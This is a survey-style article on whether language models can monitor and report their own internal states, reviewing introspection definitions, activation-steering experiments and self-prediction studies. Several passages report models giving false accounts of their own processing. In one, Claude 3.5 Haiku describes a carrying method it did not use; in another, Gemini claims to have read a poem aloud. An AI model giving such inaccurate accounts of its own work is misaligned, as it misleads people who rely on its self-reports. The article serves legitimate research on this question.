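# Functional self-monitoring in language models: access to internal states versus input-output behaviour

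## How a true self-report can arise without looking inward

A large language model is a program trained on a great deal of text to continue a text with likely words. Chatbots are language models that have been trained further, in a stage called post-training, to answer as an assistant. When asked a hard question, a chatbot may add a self-report, which is a remark about itself, such as that it is unsure or that it worked out a sum in two steps. Functional self-monitoring means that information about the model's internal state shapes the self-report. It is called "functional" because the definition doesn't depend on whether the model experiences anything.

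Psychologists class self-monitoring as part of metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, surveyed the research on language models and found conflicting results and no agreed definition. Part of the difficulty is that a true self-report is, on its own, little evidence that the speaker looked inward. For example, a person can correctly say that their liver is filtering blood because they know that livers do this, without observing their own.

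### From prompt to word

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses the example prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of". A language model first splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. (One version of Meta's Llama splits "Colosseum" into four.) It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and a small network that works on each position separately. Both parts add their results to the existing vector, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) explains. This running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. Activations are the numbers the model computes along the way, and together they make up its internal state.

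Attention lets each position read from itself and earlier positions but not from later ones, so information can move from "Colosseum" to the stream above "city" but not back. After the last layer, a final step converts the last position's vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program draws one token, perhaps "Rome", appends it to the text and runs again for the next. A chat window shows only the resulting text.

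It also hides how probable the chosen word was, which matters for self-reports. A "Rome" drawn at a probability of 0.98 looks the same as one drawn at 0.40, so an outside observer, meaning a person or a second model that sees only the input and output text, cannot tell them apart from that word. The model's later computation might distinguish them, because attention at later positions reads the earlier activations as well as the words. Programs that run these models usually store what attention will need from earlier positions. *Latent Introspection* (2026) altered this stored state for a conversation's first turn without changing the words, and found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model could detect the alteration afterwards.

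This access has limits. Attention at a given layer reads earlier positions at that same layer, so anything the model computes only in the upper layers is available to later positions only in those layers. The last layer's output vector is used only to compute the word probabilities. Running the same weights (the numbers that training fixes) on the same text gives the same activations, so anyone who has the weights could recompute them. If the model has an advantage over the outside observer, it is only that the observer lacks the weights.

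### The researchers' tools

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property from a model's activations. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) gives the usual form: multiply the activation **x** by a set of learned weights **W** and squash the result to a number between 0 and 1,

P(y = 1 | **x**) = σ(**xW**).

If a probe trained on activations from right and wrong answers can classify new answers as right or wrong, the activations contain information about correctness, but the model may not use it. *Undercurrent* (2026) also mentions the known pitfall that a probe can learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the activations.

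A concept vector is a direction in the space of activations that stands for a concept. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) made one for "all caps" by recording a model's activations on a prompt in capitals and subtracting its activations on a control prompt. In a method called concept injection, researchers add the vector to the model's activations without changing the text, then ask the model about its state.

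Activation patching tests whether the model uses an activation. The experimenter runs a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, saves one activation, and substitutes it for the matching activation while the model processes a prompt about the Colosseum. Lincroft and colleagues found that moving the layer-20 activation at "Tower" was enough to change the predicted word from "Rome" to "Paris". If the prediction had stayed at "Rome", the relevant information would have been somewhere else.

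If researchers alter a model's state in 100 trials and it reports a change in 30 of them, its hit rate is 30%. If it also reports a change in 25 of 100 control trials, where nobody altered anything, its false-alarm rate is 25%, and the 30 hits are very weak evidence that it detects the alterations. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes a moderate hit rate with a false-alarm rate of 0%, which is far better evidence than a high hit rate with frequent false alarms.

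For graded reports such as "80% sure", researchers often use AUROC, the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. Suppose a model gives three right answers with confidences of 90, 80 and 60, and two wrong ones with 70 and 40. The right answer has the higher confidence in five of the six possible right-wrong pairs (the exception is 60 against 70), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, found AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937 for the stated confidence of two models on 100 trivia questions, though these figures rest on only nine and eight wrong answers.

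AUROC measures only how well a model's confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. A model that put 99% on every right answer and 98% on every wrong one would score a perfect 1 and still be far too confident in its wrong answers, which is why Liu and colleagues distinguish sensitivity (telling right answers from wrong ones) from calibration (stating the right percentages). A high AUROC shows that the reports are informative, but not where the information came from.

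### Three sources for one sentence

Suppose a model gives a birth year for a minor eighteenth-century composer and adds, "I am unsure of this answer." The statement is true because the model's probabilities were spread over a dozen possible years when it answered. The statement could still have come from any of three sources.

A model can learn to give a true self-report from its training text. People hedge when they write about obscure composers, and so do the assistants in post-training examples. A model can reproduce this habit without consulting its present state, and *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) warns of this for an almost identical sentence. The report comes out true because hedging and ignorance tend to occur together. In a clearer example from Lindsey, a model may correctly describe itself as a transformer-based language model because training taught it to, without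 inspecting its own architecture.

There is some direct evidence of this for confidence. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, asked models with public training data to put a probability on their own answers. For each answer, they retrieved ten training documents that resembled the question and answer and ten that resembled the request for a confidence rating, then estimated which had more influence on the stated number. In the 13-billion-parameter OLMo2 model, the question-related documents had more influence 0.78 times as often as the generic confidence documents. In the 7-billion-parameter version, they had more influence 1.42 times as often. The method finds documents through shared words, and its influence estimates for single documents are noisy. A strong influence from training data also does not rule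 out a role for internal state, since training shapes that state too. But the larger model's result makes it hard to assume that when it states "90%", the number is mainly about the question.

The model can also treat its own output as evidence. If it writes "around" before a date for an obscure composer, having given a different year two lines earlier, anyone with the transcript could conclude that the answer is shaky. Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, discuss a model that estimates its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are. The setting affects the style of a sample text, and the model infers the setting from that style. The report depends on the setting, but only through the text. Even if a deployed system keeps that text in a hidden "inner monologue", as they point out it may, the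 model is still reasoning from text.

This kind of inference can look like memory. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had fifteen models choose the better of two replies and then calmly told them that they had chosen the other one. Nine models almost always objected, but their earlier choice and the reasons for it were still in the conversation. When Wu ran the test with a label and no written reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance of the false claim rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Acceptance rose significantly in four of the fifteen models, while six kept objecting almost every time, which Wu attributes to their rereading the original replies. In both versions, models could catch the error from the transcript, without any trace of their earlier preference.

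The word "unsure" could come from the model's internal state. At the position where the model produced the year, its activations reflected competition among a dozen candidates, and attention at a later position could read that information. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites a roughly similar finding that a model computes its confidence while it answers, stores it at positions next to the answer and retrieves it for the report.

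Researchers can separate this source from the other two by changing the model's internal state while leaving the text alone. If they narrow the spread to a single year, a report that depends on the spread should change to "I am sure", while a hedge copied from training text or inferred from the transcript should stay the same. Real reports may well combine these sources. A model could learn the vocabulary of doubt from human writing and still have an internal signal that governs when it uses that vocabulary, so evidence for one source is seldom evidence against the others.

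### The model that said it carried the one

Researchers can sometimes compare a self-report with the computation it describes. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, without writing out any steps. One path estimates that a number near 36 plus a number near 60 is near 92. The other works out only the last digit, where a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model combines "near 92" with "ends in 5" and outputs 95, without carrying a one in either path.

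The last-digit path affects the model's output. The same "6 plus 9" component became active when the model predicted the year in a journal citation, where volume 36 of a journal founded around 1960 points to 1995. When the researchers swapped in the component for "9 plus 9", the predicted year became 1998.

Then they asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method children learn at school, but it was not the one the model had just used. Anthropic's explanation is that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic directly, without such hints. Nothing in training made its explanations match its methods.

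If the circuit had carried the one, the model would presumably have given the same explanation from the same source, and the explanation would have been true. It would also have passed a test that scored only accuracy.

The negative result also calls for caution, because Anthropic says that its method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, so the untraced part could include a carrying step. The question is also slightly ambiguous, since people who ask "how did you get that?" often want a justification rather than an account of the steps taken. The failure does not seem to be a limit of the architecture, since attention could reach the relevant activations at earlier positions. More likely, training never encouraged the model to use them in an explanation.

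### People do this too

Psychologists found the same problem in people. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passersby to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. People favoured the rightmost pair over the leftmost by almost four to one, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, virtually everyone denied that it had influenced them. They also describe an older experiment in which people had to tie together two hanging cords too far apart to reach at once. Most solved it soon after the experimenter casually set one cord swinging, but fewer than a third reported the hint, even under persistent questioning. Those who had also seen a useless hint credited that one instead.

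Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their own behaviour using general theories about what causes what. If the theory happens to fit the case, the report is correct even though it involved no introspection. Their evidence was that observers who had only read a description of an experiment gave much the same explanations as the participants. Research on language models uses an outside observer for the same purpose. Nisbett and Wilson did not claim that people could never report accurately. Their subjects answered seconds or minutes after the event, without any training in self-observation.

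Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, thought the comparison with observers had stalled. They instead asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, secretly swapped the photographs, and asked them to explain their choice. In their first study, people noticed at most 26% of the swaps. The reasons people gave for faces they had rejected hardly differed from those they gave for real choices. Wu found the same blindness in 50 people rating written chatbot replies, who missed 91% of the swaps.

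*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) disputes the sceptical reading. It argues that the stocking study has been misapplied, because the causes of a decision differ from the process of deciding. A shopper may not know that position swayed the choice and still be right about having compared the weave. A similar distinction may apply to language models. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a false account of how it reached 95, but that leaves open whether it could have said correctly how certain it was of the answer.

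## What counts as access to one's own states

Researchers define access to one's own states in several ways, and a self-report can meet one definition but not another. Even if Claude 3.5 Haiku had correctly said how certain it was of its answer of 95, they would disagree about whether it had access to its own certainty. A model's report of its own sampling temperature is a convenient case for testing all the definitions because researchers have already argued over it.

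After its last layer, a model has a score z for every token in its vocabulary. The program that runs the model divides these scores by the temperature T and then turns them into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

If "grey" scores 2 points above "quivering", it is about 55 times as likely at a temperature (T) of 0.5 but only about 4 times as likely at 1.5, which is why high temperatures give odd text. The user or developer can set T for each request. The scores are divided by T after all the layers have run, so T affects the activations only through the words it helps to select.

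### A causal link from state to report

Under Comsa and Shanahan's "lightweight" definition, a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report.

The definition excludes some self-reports. Comsa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. The model listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it cannot do. A charitable reader could match some of the steps to real computation, since the rhymes in the first lines did influence the later ones. But Comsa and Shanahan judged that the model was imitating how human writers describe their work, with no relevant causal link from the writing to the description.

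Comsa and Shanahan found sampling temperature a better test case. Humans have no equivalent for a model to imitate, and the setting can change from one request to the next, so a model cannot have memorised it. When they asked Gemini Pro 1.0 directly, it usually denied having a temperature, and sometimes took the question to be about body heat. They then had it write a sentence about elephants and judge its temperature from that sentence. At a setting of 0.5 it wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth", called this simple and factual, and answered LOW. At 1.5 it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered HIGH. Comsa and Shanahan count inferring the temperature from the style of the text as a minimal case of introspection, though they did not measure how often the answers were right.

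Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object with an example in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the reading when they wake. If the person then says "I have a fever", the report is accurate and caused by the fever, but it is not introspection in the usual sense. Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, imagines someone who writes a paragraph about elephants and then tries to judge, from the paragraph alone, whether they felt anxious while writing it. They may well be right, but they could judge a stranger's anxiety from a paragraph in the same way.

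Zakharova connects this with what philosophers call immunity to error through misidentification. A person who feels hungry might be wrong about the feeling but cannot sensibly ask, "Someone is hungry, but is it me?" A model that infers a high temperature from a wild sentence can be wrong about whose temperature it is, because another system could have written the sentence.

### Beating an outsider on the same budget

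Song and colleagues count a process as introspection only if it gives information about the system's internal states more reliably than any process that a third party without special knowledge of the situation could use with the same amount of computation or less. Self-reports can meet this standard even if they are far from perfect. Their motive is practical, since asking the model about itself gains nothing if an outside evaluator can do as well with the same effort.

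The limit on an outsider's effort is essential because anyone with the weights can recompute a model's activations. Without it, an outsider could match any self-report, and no model would qualify. But the limit has the odd consequence that if somebody invented an easy-to-use probe for some internal state, a model that had been introspecting on that state would no longer count as doing so, even though the model hadn't changed.

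Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, avoid this by restricting what the outsider may see. They say a model has "strict privileged access" to a quantity if the model can reliably recover it because its internal states encode it, but an observer who knows only the model's input and output text cannot. They compare this to hunger, which other people have to infer from outward signs. Whether a model meets this definition still depends on how much text the observer gets. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that an observer who sees only one conversation may be unable to work out how a model weighs its options, while one who can sample many of its choices can estimate this quite well.

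Song and colleagues ran two studies of how GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash report their own sampling temperature. In the first, they asked for a "factual" sentence, a "crazy" sentence or just a sentence, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game *World of Warcraft*). They ran each of the nine prompts three times at each of 21 temperatures between 0 and 2. All four models nearly always reported HIGH after a crazy sentence and LOW after a factual one. Three of the four also reported HIGH more often for the imaginary creatures than for elephants.

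This weakens the temperature case even under the lightweight definition. Suppose a model running at a temperature of 1.8 writes a crazy sentence on request and reports its temperature as HIGH. The report is accurate, but the model would almost certainly have given it at 0.2 as well, so the word "crazy", rather than the temperature, explains the answer. Song and colleagues do allow that the procedure may show some causal sensitivity to temperature, but too little to make the reports reliable.

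In the second study, Song and colleagues added outside observers, using sentences the models had written at temperatures of at most 0.5 or at least 1.5. They compared a model's judgement of the temperature straight after writing a sentence with its judgement when shown the prompt and sentence afresh, and with other models' judgements. The writers had no advantage, and neither they nor the outsiders were more accurate than chance. Aoki and colleagues cite this work as showing that an outside model can infer the temperature, which seems too strong given the outsiders' results. It is safer to conclude that the models could not tell the temperature on this task, whether the sentence was their own or another model's.

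In principle, a model could do better than an outsider here. At a high temperature, the program often draws words that the model had given a low probability. A model that detected this from its earlier activations would have information that another model, with different probabilities, lacks. These results show no sign that the four models used it.

### Conditions on the route

Lindsey defines introspective awareness by four criteria for a model's description of its own state. The description must be accurate. It must also be grounded, meaning that it depends causally on the state and would change if the state changed. The state must influence the description internally, not through words the model has already produced. Finally, the description must come from a metacognitive representation, an internal representation of the state itself, and not be a direct translation of the state into words.

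Internality rules out the temperature reports, since temperature can affect a report only through the sampled words. It also rules out cases where a model infers from its own strange replies that a user has jailbroken it (tricked it into ignoring its restrictions), or detects after a few sentences that researchers have steered it towards some obsession.

This standard can give a different result from the test that Song and colleagues propose. Suppose a model reads its own uncertainty internally but judges it correctly only 60% of the time, while an outsider who knows which questions are hard is right 75% of the time with less computation. The model's reports could satisfy internality but would fail their test. The two standards give the same result when researchers change the activations and leave the text alone, because the outsider then has no evidence of the change. *Emergent Introspection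 in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) accordingly describes Lindsey's injection experiment as a demonstration of privileged access.

The fourth condition addresses a difficult case. Researchers ask a model what it is thinking about while stimulating neurons that make it more likely to say "love". The model begins "I am thinking about", a natural way to answer, and the stimulation then leads it to add "love". The report is accurate, it depends on the stimulation, and the influence is internal. But the model may not have registered any thought about love before it completed the sentence.

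Lindsey avoids this problem by asking whether the model notices any unexpected thoughts. A push towards "love" does not in itself favour the word "yes". If a model says yes when researchers have applied a push and no when they have not, some further step must lie between the push and the answer, even if the model has registered only that something is unusual. Lindsey treats this as indirect evidence and does not claim to have shown the metacognitive representation directly.

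### Using a state and representing it

Singh and colleagues consider privileged access necessary but not sufficient. They also require second-order computation, meaning the report comes from a representation about another representation in the model, such as "my answer was a guess".

One argument against counting mere dependence on internal states as introspection is that all computation in a language model uses its activations. When a model labels a film review "negative", it computes the label from its activations, and researchers could change the label to "positive" by changing those activations in the right way. By that standard, sentiment analysis would count as introspection, even though the label is about the review.

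Singh and colleagues compare what is missing to reflection in programming languages. An ordinary program uses the values in memory, for instance by adding tax to a price. A reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values, such as the fact that a variable named "price" holds a number, and act on those descriptions. A transformer always uses its activations, but it may or may not have descriptions of them. The analogy is less helpful for finding out whether it does, because programming languages have explicit commands for reflection, whereas a transformer would hold both the state and any description of it as unlabelled vectors, perhaps in the same residual stream.

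Accurate reports cannot settle whether a model has access to its own states, because a very simple rule could produce them. The rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the norm, or length, of a state vector exceeds a threshold. Suppose the vector at some position normally has a length of about 100, and researchers inject a concept vector of length 60 at right angles to it. The new length is √(100² + 60²), or about 117. With a threshold of 110, the rule would catch every such injection, and it would raise no false alarms if the ordinary lengths never reached 110.

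The rule's reports are accurate, grounded and internal, and an outsider with only the text could not match them. They would also pass the yes-or-no question that Lindsey uses as indirect evidence of metacognition. But the rule responds only to the vector's length. It would give the same report if an unusual prompt produced a long vector, and it would miss an injection that left the length unchanged.

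Singh and colleagues draw on the philosopher William Ramsey to answer the possible objection that a tripwire is still a monitor, if a crude one. Ramsey argued that calling something a representation should explain more than calling it a reliable causal relay. A bimetallic strip bends as the temperature changes, but saying that it "represents" the temperature adds little unless some larger system uses it as a stand-in for the temperature.

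They suggest some evidence that would favour a real monitor, although none of it would be conclusive. A representation of "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many relevant kinds of abnormality. Other parts of the model should use it as information about the model's processing, for example when determining whether to hedge. Researchers should also be able to separate the representation from its usual cue. In the example above, they could shrink the altered vector back to a length of 100 and see whether the model still reported an injection.

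Nobody has a direct test for this definition. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this, explaining that philosophers do not agree on what makes one state represent another. Their experiments test a weaker condition, and they say that a model that passed would still not have shown second-order computation.

### Whether people have an inner scanner

The strongest definition also relies on a particular account of self-knowledge. The philosopher David Armstrong thought that people know their own minds through an inner sense, which scans mental states roughly as perception scans the world. Some philosophers doubt that people have such a sense. Singh and colleagues criticize claims that language models have a dedicated capacity of this kind.

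Carruthers (2011), in *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive*, argues that people use a single "mindreading" faculty to understand both themselves and others. This faculty interprets sensory evidence, and a person's only advantage in their own case is extra evidence, such as inner speech and mental images. *The Opacity of Mind*, a review of Carruthers's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, traces the idea to Gilbert Ryle, who held that people find out about themselves in principle the same way they find out about others.

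Carruthers illustrates the theory with experiments in which people write essays against their own opinions. People who oppose higher tuition fees report weaker opposition after arguing for them if they believe they freely chose to do so. Those who think they had little choice report the same opposition as before, though their arguments are typically just as good. When the experimenter first asks how important the issue is, people who believe they chose freely play down its importance and then report opposing the fees as much as before. On this account, they give whichever answer makes them feel better about what they did. If they had direct access to their real belief, they would know they were lying and would feel worse.

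A commenter on Carruthers's essay replies that defenders of privileged access already accept that people make mistakes about themselves. To refute them, one would have to show that people know their own thoughts no better than they know other people's.

Alex Byrne also explains self-knowledge without the scanner, but in a different way. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Transparency and Self-Knowledge* gives the central rule of his theory as "If p, believe that you believe that p". To find out whether they believe it will rain, a person considers the weather rather than their own mind. In an example from *Self-Knowledge and Transparency* (2011), someone who tries to introspect their experience of a blue mug seems to find only the mug and its blueness.

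Both theories apply easily to language models. If Carruthers is right, a model that infers its temperature from its own sentence is using the same general method as a person, but with poor results. Comsa and Shanahan say that their definition matches accounts of this type. Byrne's rule would let a model report a belief without representing any of its activations. If asked whether it believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, it could work out where the tower is and put "I believe" in front of the answer. If researchers altered its activations so that it placed the tower in Rome, its report would change too. The report would be accurate, grounded and internal without relying on a second-order representation.

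Singh and colleagues accept that the inferential kind of self-knowledge is easier to achieve, but say that it does not motivate the claims about emergent introspective awareness. This is a fair answer for injected concepts. A model cannot find out by considering the outside world whether someone has tampered with its activations, and when it produces the first word of its answer, it has no words of its own to interpret. The answer is much less convincing for reports of belief, and perhaps of confidence, because requiring an inner scanner for these would hold models to a standard that people may not meet.

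### The thermostat objection

The weaker definitions face the opposite complaint, that they let in almost anything. In *What forms could introspective systems take?*, Kammerer and Frankish (2023) count any process as introspection if it gives a system a representation of its current mental states that the system can use to control its current behaviour. The system does not have to represent the states *as* mental states. They made the definition broad enough to cover animals, AI systems and even aliens, and it accommodates the theories of Armstrong, Byrne and Carruthers.

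Zakharova replies that ordinary self-regulation has the same structure as introspection under Kammerer and Frankish's definition. The human immune system regulates itself without introspection, and so does a smart heating system whose thermostats monitor every room, exchange readings, adjust the heat and send updates to the owner's phone. Kammerer and Frankish could say that a thermostat's states are not mental, but their definition does not require a system to represent its states as mental, so the mechanism could be identical in a system that introspects and one that does not. Zakharova adds that if the thermostats tracked a person's mental states, that person could "introspect" by checking the readouts.

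Philosophers usually make a similar distinction for people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010), some parts of the brain may constantly monitor others, but this is not generally what philosophers mean by introspection. Some philosophers disagree because they think conscious experience itself requires constant inner monitoring.

Stoljar, in *How Not to Identify a Research Program Concerning Introspection*, parodies the liberal definition with "bistrospection", a process by which a system represents local restaurants in a way that lets it use the information to control its behaviour. A phone search for nearby restaurants would qualify, as would aliens who mistake an Indian restaurant for a rival's fuel store, but the two have nothing of interest in common. Stoljar would restrict introspection to conscious states and to a distinctive process, unlike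 the perception and inference people use to learn about other minds. The first restriction goes beyond a functional definition, but the second can be part of one and would exclude the temperature reports.

The objection is stronger against the word "introspection" than against the idea of functional self-monitoring. Zakharova accepts that a system whose reports reliably depended on its internal states would be monitoring itself, and denies only that this would be introspection, which on this view also requires a subject that persists over time. A mechanic can test whether a warning light responds to engine heat or to a timer without deciding whether the car introspects. The heating system does show that a causal link is a very modest finding, and that it matters which state the report tracks and how that state affects the report.

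### What each definition would take to satisfy

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) describes experiments that measure whether a model meets Lindsey's conditions. The experimenters altered the activations at a known position, so they knew what the correct report was. They kept the visible text the same and scored only the first token of the model's answer, which the model produced before it had any output of its own to read. Testing the other definitions requires different evidence.

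| Definition | Evidence it would need | Do the temperature reports qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Comsa and Shanahan: an accurate report with a causal link from the state | Change the state and show that the report follows, by any route | In their chosen examples, but not when the prompt dictates the style |
| Song and colleagues: more reliable than any outside method of equal or lower cost | Compare the model with the best outside methods on the same computing budget | No, the writers did no better than other models |
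| Aoki and colleagues: the model can recover the quantity and a text-only observer cannot | Show that the model succeeds where the best text-only predictors fail | No, the models could not reliably recover it themselves |
| Lindsey: accuracy, grounding, internality and metacognitive representation | Change activations under fixed text, score the report before the model can read its own output, and find the intermediate representation | No, the information passes through sampled words |
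| Singh and colleagues: privileged access and second-order computation | Rule out cues in the input, find cases where a monitor and a simple detector would give different reports, and trace the internal mechanism | No, they fail on privileged access |

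## Predicting one's own behaviour better than an outsider can

Researchers can test for privileged access without looking at a model's activations. They ask a model how it would respond to a prompt, give it that prompt in a separate conversation, and compare the prediction with the response. A second model also predicts the first model's responses. If the first model has information about itself that no record of its behaviour contains, it should predict better than the second, even when both have been given the same record.

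*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) began this line of work, and most later studies reuse its design. Under its definition, a model M1's correct report of a fact about itself counts as introspective if a stronger model M2, given M1's training data and the same question, does not report the fact correctly. "I am GPT-4o" would fail this test, because that sentence is probably in the training data or the prompt. "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication" might pass, but would fail if M1's training data included enough corrections of its answers for M2 to draw the same conclusion.

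### One target, two predictors

In one conversation, the model continues the prompt "Near the summits of Mount", perhaps with "Fuji". In another, the researchers ask the model to suppose it had received this prompt and to name the second character of its response. The right answer for "Fuji" is "u". They ask for a property of the response because, if asked for the response itself, the model could ignore the word "suppose" and just continue the prompt. Other questions ask whether the model's next number in a sequence would be even, or whether it would pick the more wealth-seeking of two business decisions. The model must answer without writing out any reasoning.

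Binder and colleagues trained each model on 30,000 such questions, paired with the correct answers about its own behaviour. They used six datasets for training and six others for testing, but asked about the same properties in both. For example, a model might learn to predict the second character of its Wikipedia completions and then be tested on the same question about lists of animals. The baseline was the score from always giving the most common answer to each type of question. GPT-4o scored 32.6% before training, roughly the same as this baseline, and 49.4% after.

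They then trained a second model, M2, on the same number and mix of examples of M1's behaviour. Training M1 had slightly changed its behaviour, so they took M2's examples from the trained version, which if anything helped M2. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, generally the stronger model, predicted Llama with only 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6%. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability cannot explain both results. GPT-4 also had an advantage in predicting itself, but GPT-3.5's advantage was only 0.8 percentage points.

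More training examples did not seem to help the outside model. In a separate check, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. The design resembles the equal-budget standard that Song and colleagues proposed, but equalises training examples instead of computation.

The experiment is weaker than the definition because M2 received only examples of M1's behaviour, not M1's training data. Binder and colleagues assume that the two are about as useful, but they may not be. If Llama completes a sentence about 1931 in an unusual way because of something in its pretraining data, M2 may never learn this from 30,000 examples of Llama's other completions. Llama would then predict itself better because of what it had learned about the world.

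### Likelihoods and changed behaviour

Two further results are hard to explain if M1 had only memorised a description of itself. The training examples recorded M1's most likely response to each prompt but not how likely it was. Suppose a model asked for an animal outputs "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. If it can predict its own behaviour accurately, it should give "a" as the second character 70% of the time. On lists of animals, training Llama on its own behaviour reduced the average gap between predicted and actual probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7, while after cross-training the gap was still 21.3. Llama improved less on other properties.

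In the second check, Binder and colleagues took M1, here a GPT-4o model that had already learned to predict itself, and changed its behaviour by training it on 1,000 ordinary responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no hypothetical questions. On prompts where the model's responses had changed, its predictions matched the new response 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7%. If the model had been relying on a memorised description of itself, its predictions should have matched the old responses more often. The predictions were still wrong most of the time, but these figures cover only prompts where the model's behaviour had just changed.

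### Where the advantage stopped

M1 did no better than the baseline when the response was long. It could not predict the sentiment of a film review it would write, the name of the main character in its story, or the length of its response.

Llama also had no advantage on a more practical question, whether it would abandon an answer when the user asked "Are you sure?". It learned to predict this with 74.5% accuracy, well above the 50% baseline, but GPT-4o learned to predict Llama's behaviour with 76.5% accuracy. The training did not consistently improve results on other tests of self-knowledge, except on a token-prediction task that closely resembled the training questions.

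### Replacing the stranger with a twin

GPT-4o and Llama differ in many ways that have nothing to do with self-knowledge, so either model may predict its own behaviour better than the other can simply because the other is so different. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) therefore tested whether a model's answers fit its own behaviour better than they fit the behaviour of a nearly identical model.

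They did not train the models to predict themselves. They took pairs of sentences that differ in one feature, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps", and measured each model's preference in two ways. The direct measure compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the two sentences:

ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂).

The second measure, ΔMeta, comes from asking the model which sentence is better English, with "1" or "2" as the answer. Models can favour one label, so the researchers asked twice, with S₁ listed first in prompt p₁ and second in prompt p₂, and averaged:

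ΔMeta = ½ [log P("1"|p₁) − log P("2"|p₁) + log P("2"|p₂) − log P("1"|p₂)].

On both measures, a positive number means the model prefers S₁. Song and colleagues then correlated the answers of each model A with the sentence probabilities of every model B, including A. If A has privileged access, its answers should fit its own probabilities better than the similarity between models alone would predict.

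Suppose there are five sentence pairs. Model B comes from another company, and A′ is model A retrained from a different random starting point. The numbers below are invented.

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 | Pair 5 | Correlation with A's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's answers (ΔMeta) | 1 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −1 | |
| A's probabilities (ΔDirect) | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 0.8 |
| B's probabilities | 0 | 2 | −1 | 1 | −2 | 0.4 |
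| A′'s probabilities | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 0.9 |

Compared only with B, A seems to have special knowledge of itself, because its answers fit its own probabilities twice as well as they fit B's. But they fit the twin's probabilities even better, so the gap between A and B could be entirely due to B being a different kind of model. If the twin's values had been 2, 0, 1, −1 and −2, its correlation with A would still have been 0.9, but its correlation with A's answers would have been only 0.6. The correlation of 0.8 between A's answers and its own probabilities would then have been evidence of privileged access.

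Song and colleagues ran this comparison on 21 open models with between 1.5 billion and 405 billion parameters. For the grammar test, they used the 294 sentence pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed. The models' answers and probabilities were both accurate, but they agreed poorly with each other, and the correlation never exceeded 0.25 even within one model. A model's answers fitted its own probabilities no better than those of an otherwise identical model trained from a different random start. Once the researchers controlled for similarity, a model's answers fitted the probabilities of other models, both in the same family and unrelated, about 0.05 better than its own.

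In a second experiment, the models were asked which of two words better continued a text, and the result was the same. Some of the texts were nonsense sentences or random strings of words, which had no correct answer that could lead all the models to agree.

Comparing a model with its twin leaves little room for an advantage to appear. The twins' sentence probabilities were so alike that the researchers could not statistically distinguish a model's similarity to its twin from its similarity to itself. Comparisons with less similar models left more room but showed no advantage. The wording of the questions also matters, because "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" is a question about English, and a model could answer it well without consulting the probabilities it would assign to the sentences. Binder and colleagues had asked explicitly about the model's own output.

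### Self-prediction without special training

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, looked for an advantage in models that had not been trained to predict themselves. They define a model's policy, π(a|s), as its rule for choosing the next word, given by the probability of word a after text s. Policy introspection means working out some property of the policy without first writing the response. They distinguish this from mechanistic introspection, which concerns the model's parameters and activations. Their benchmark, Introspect-Bench, does not test mechanistic introspection.

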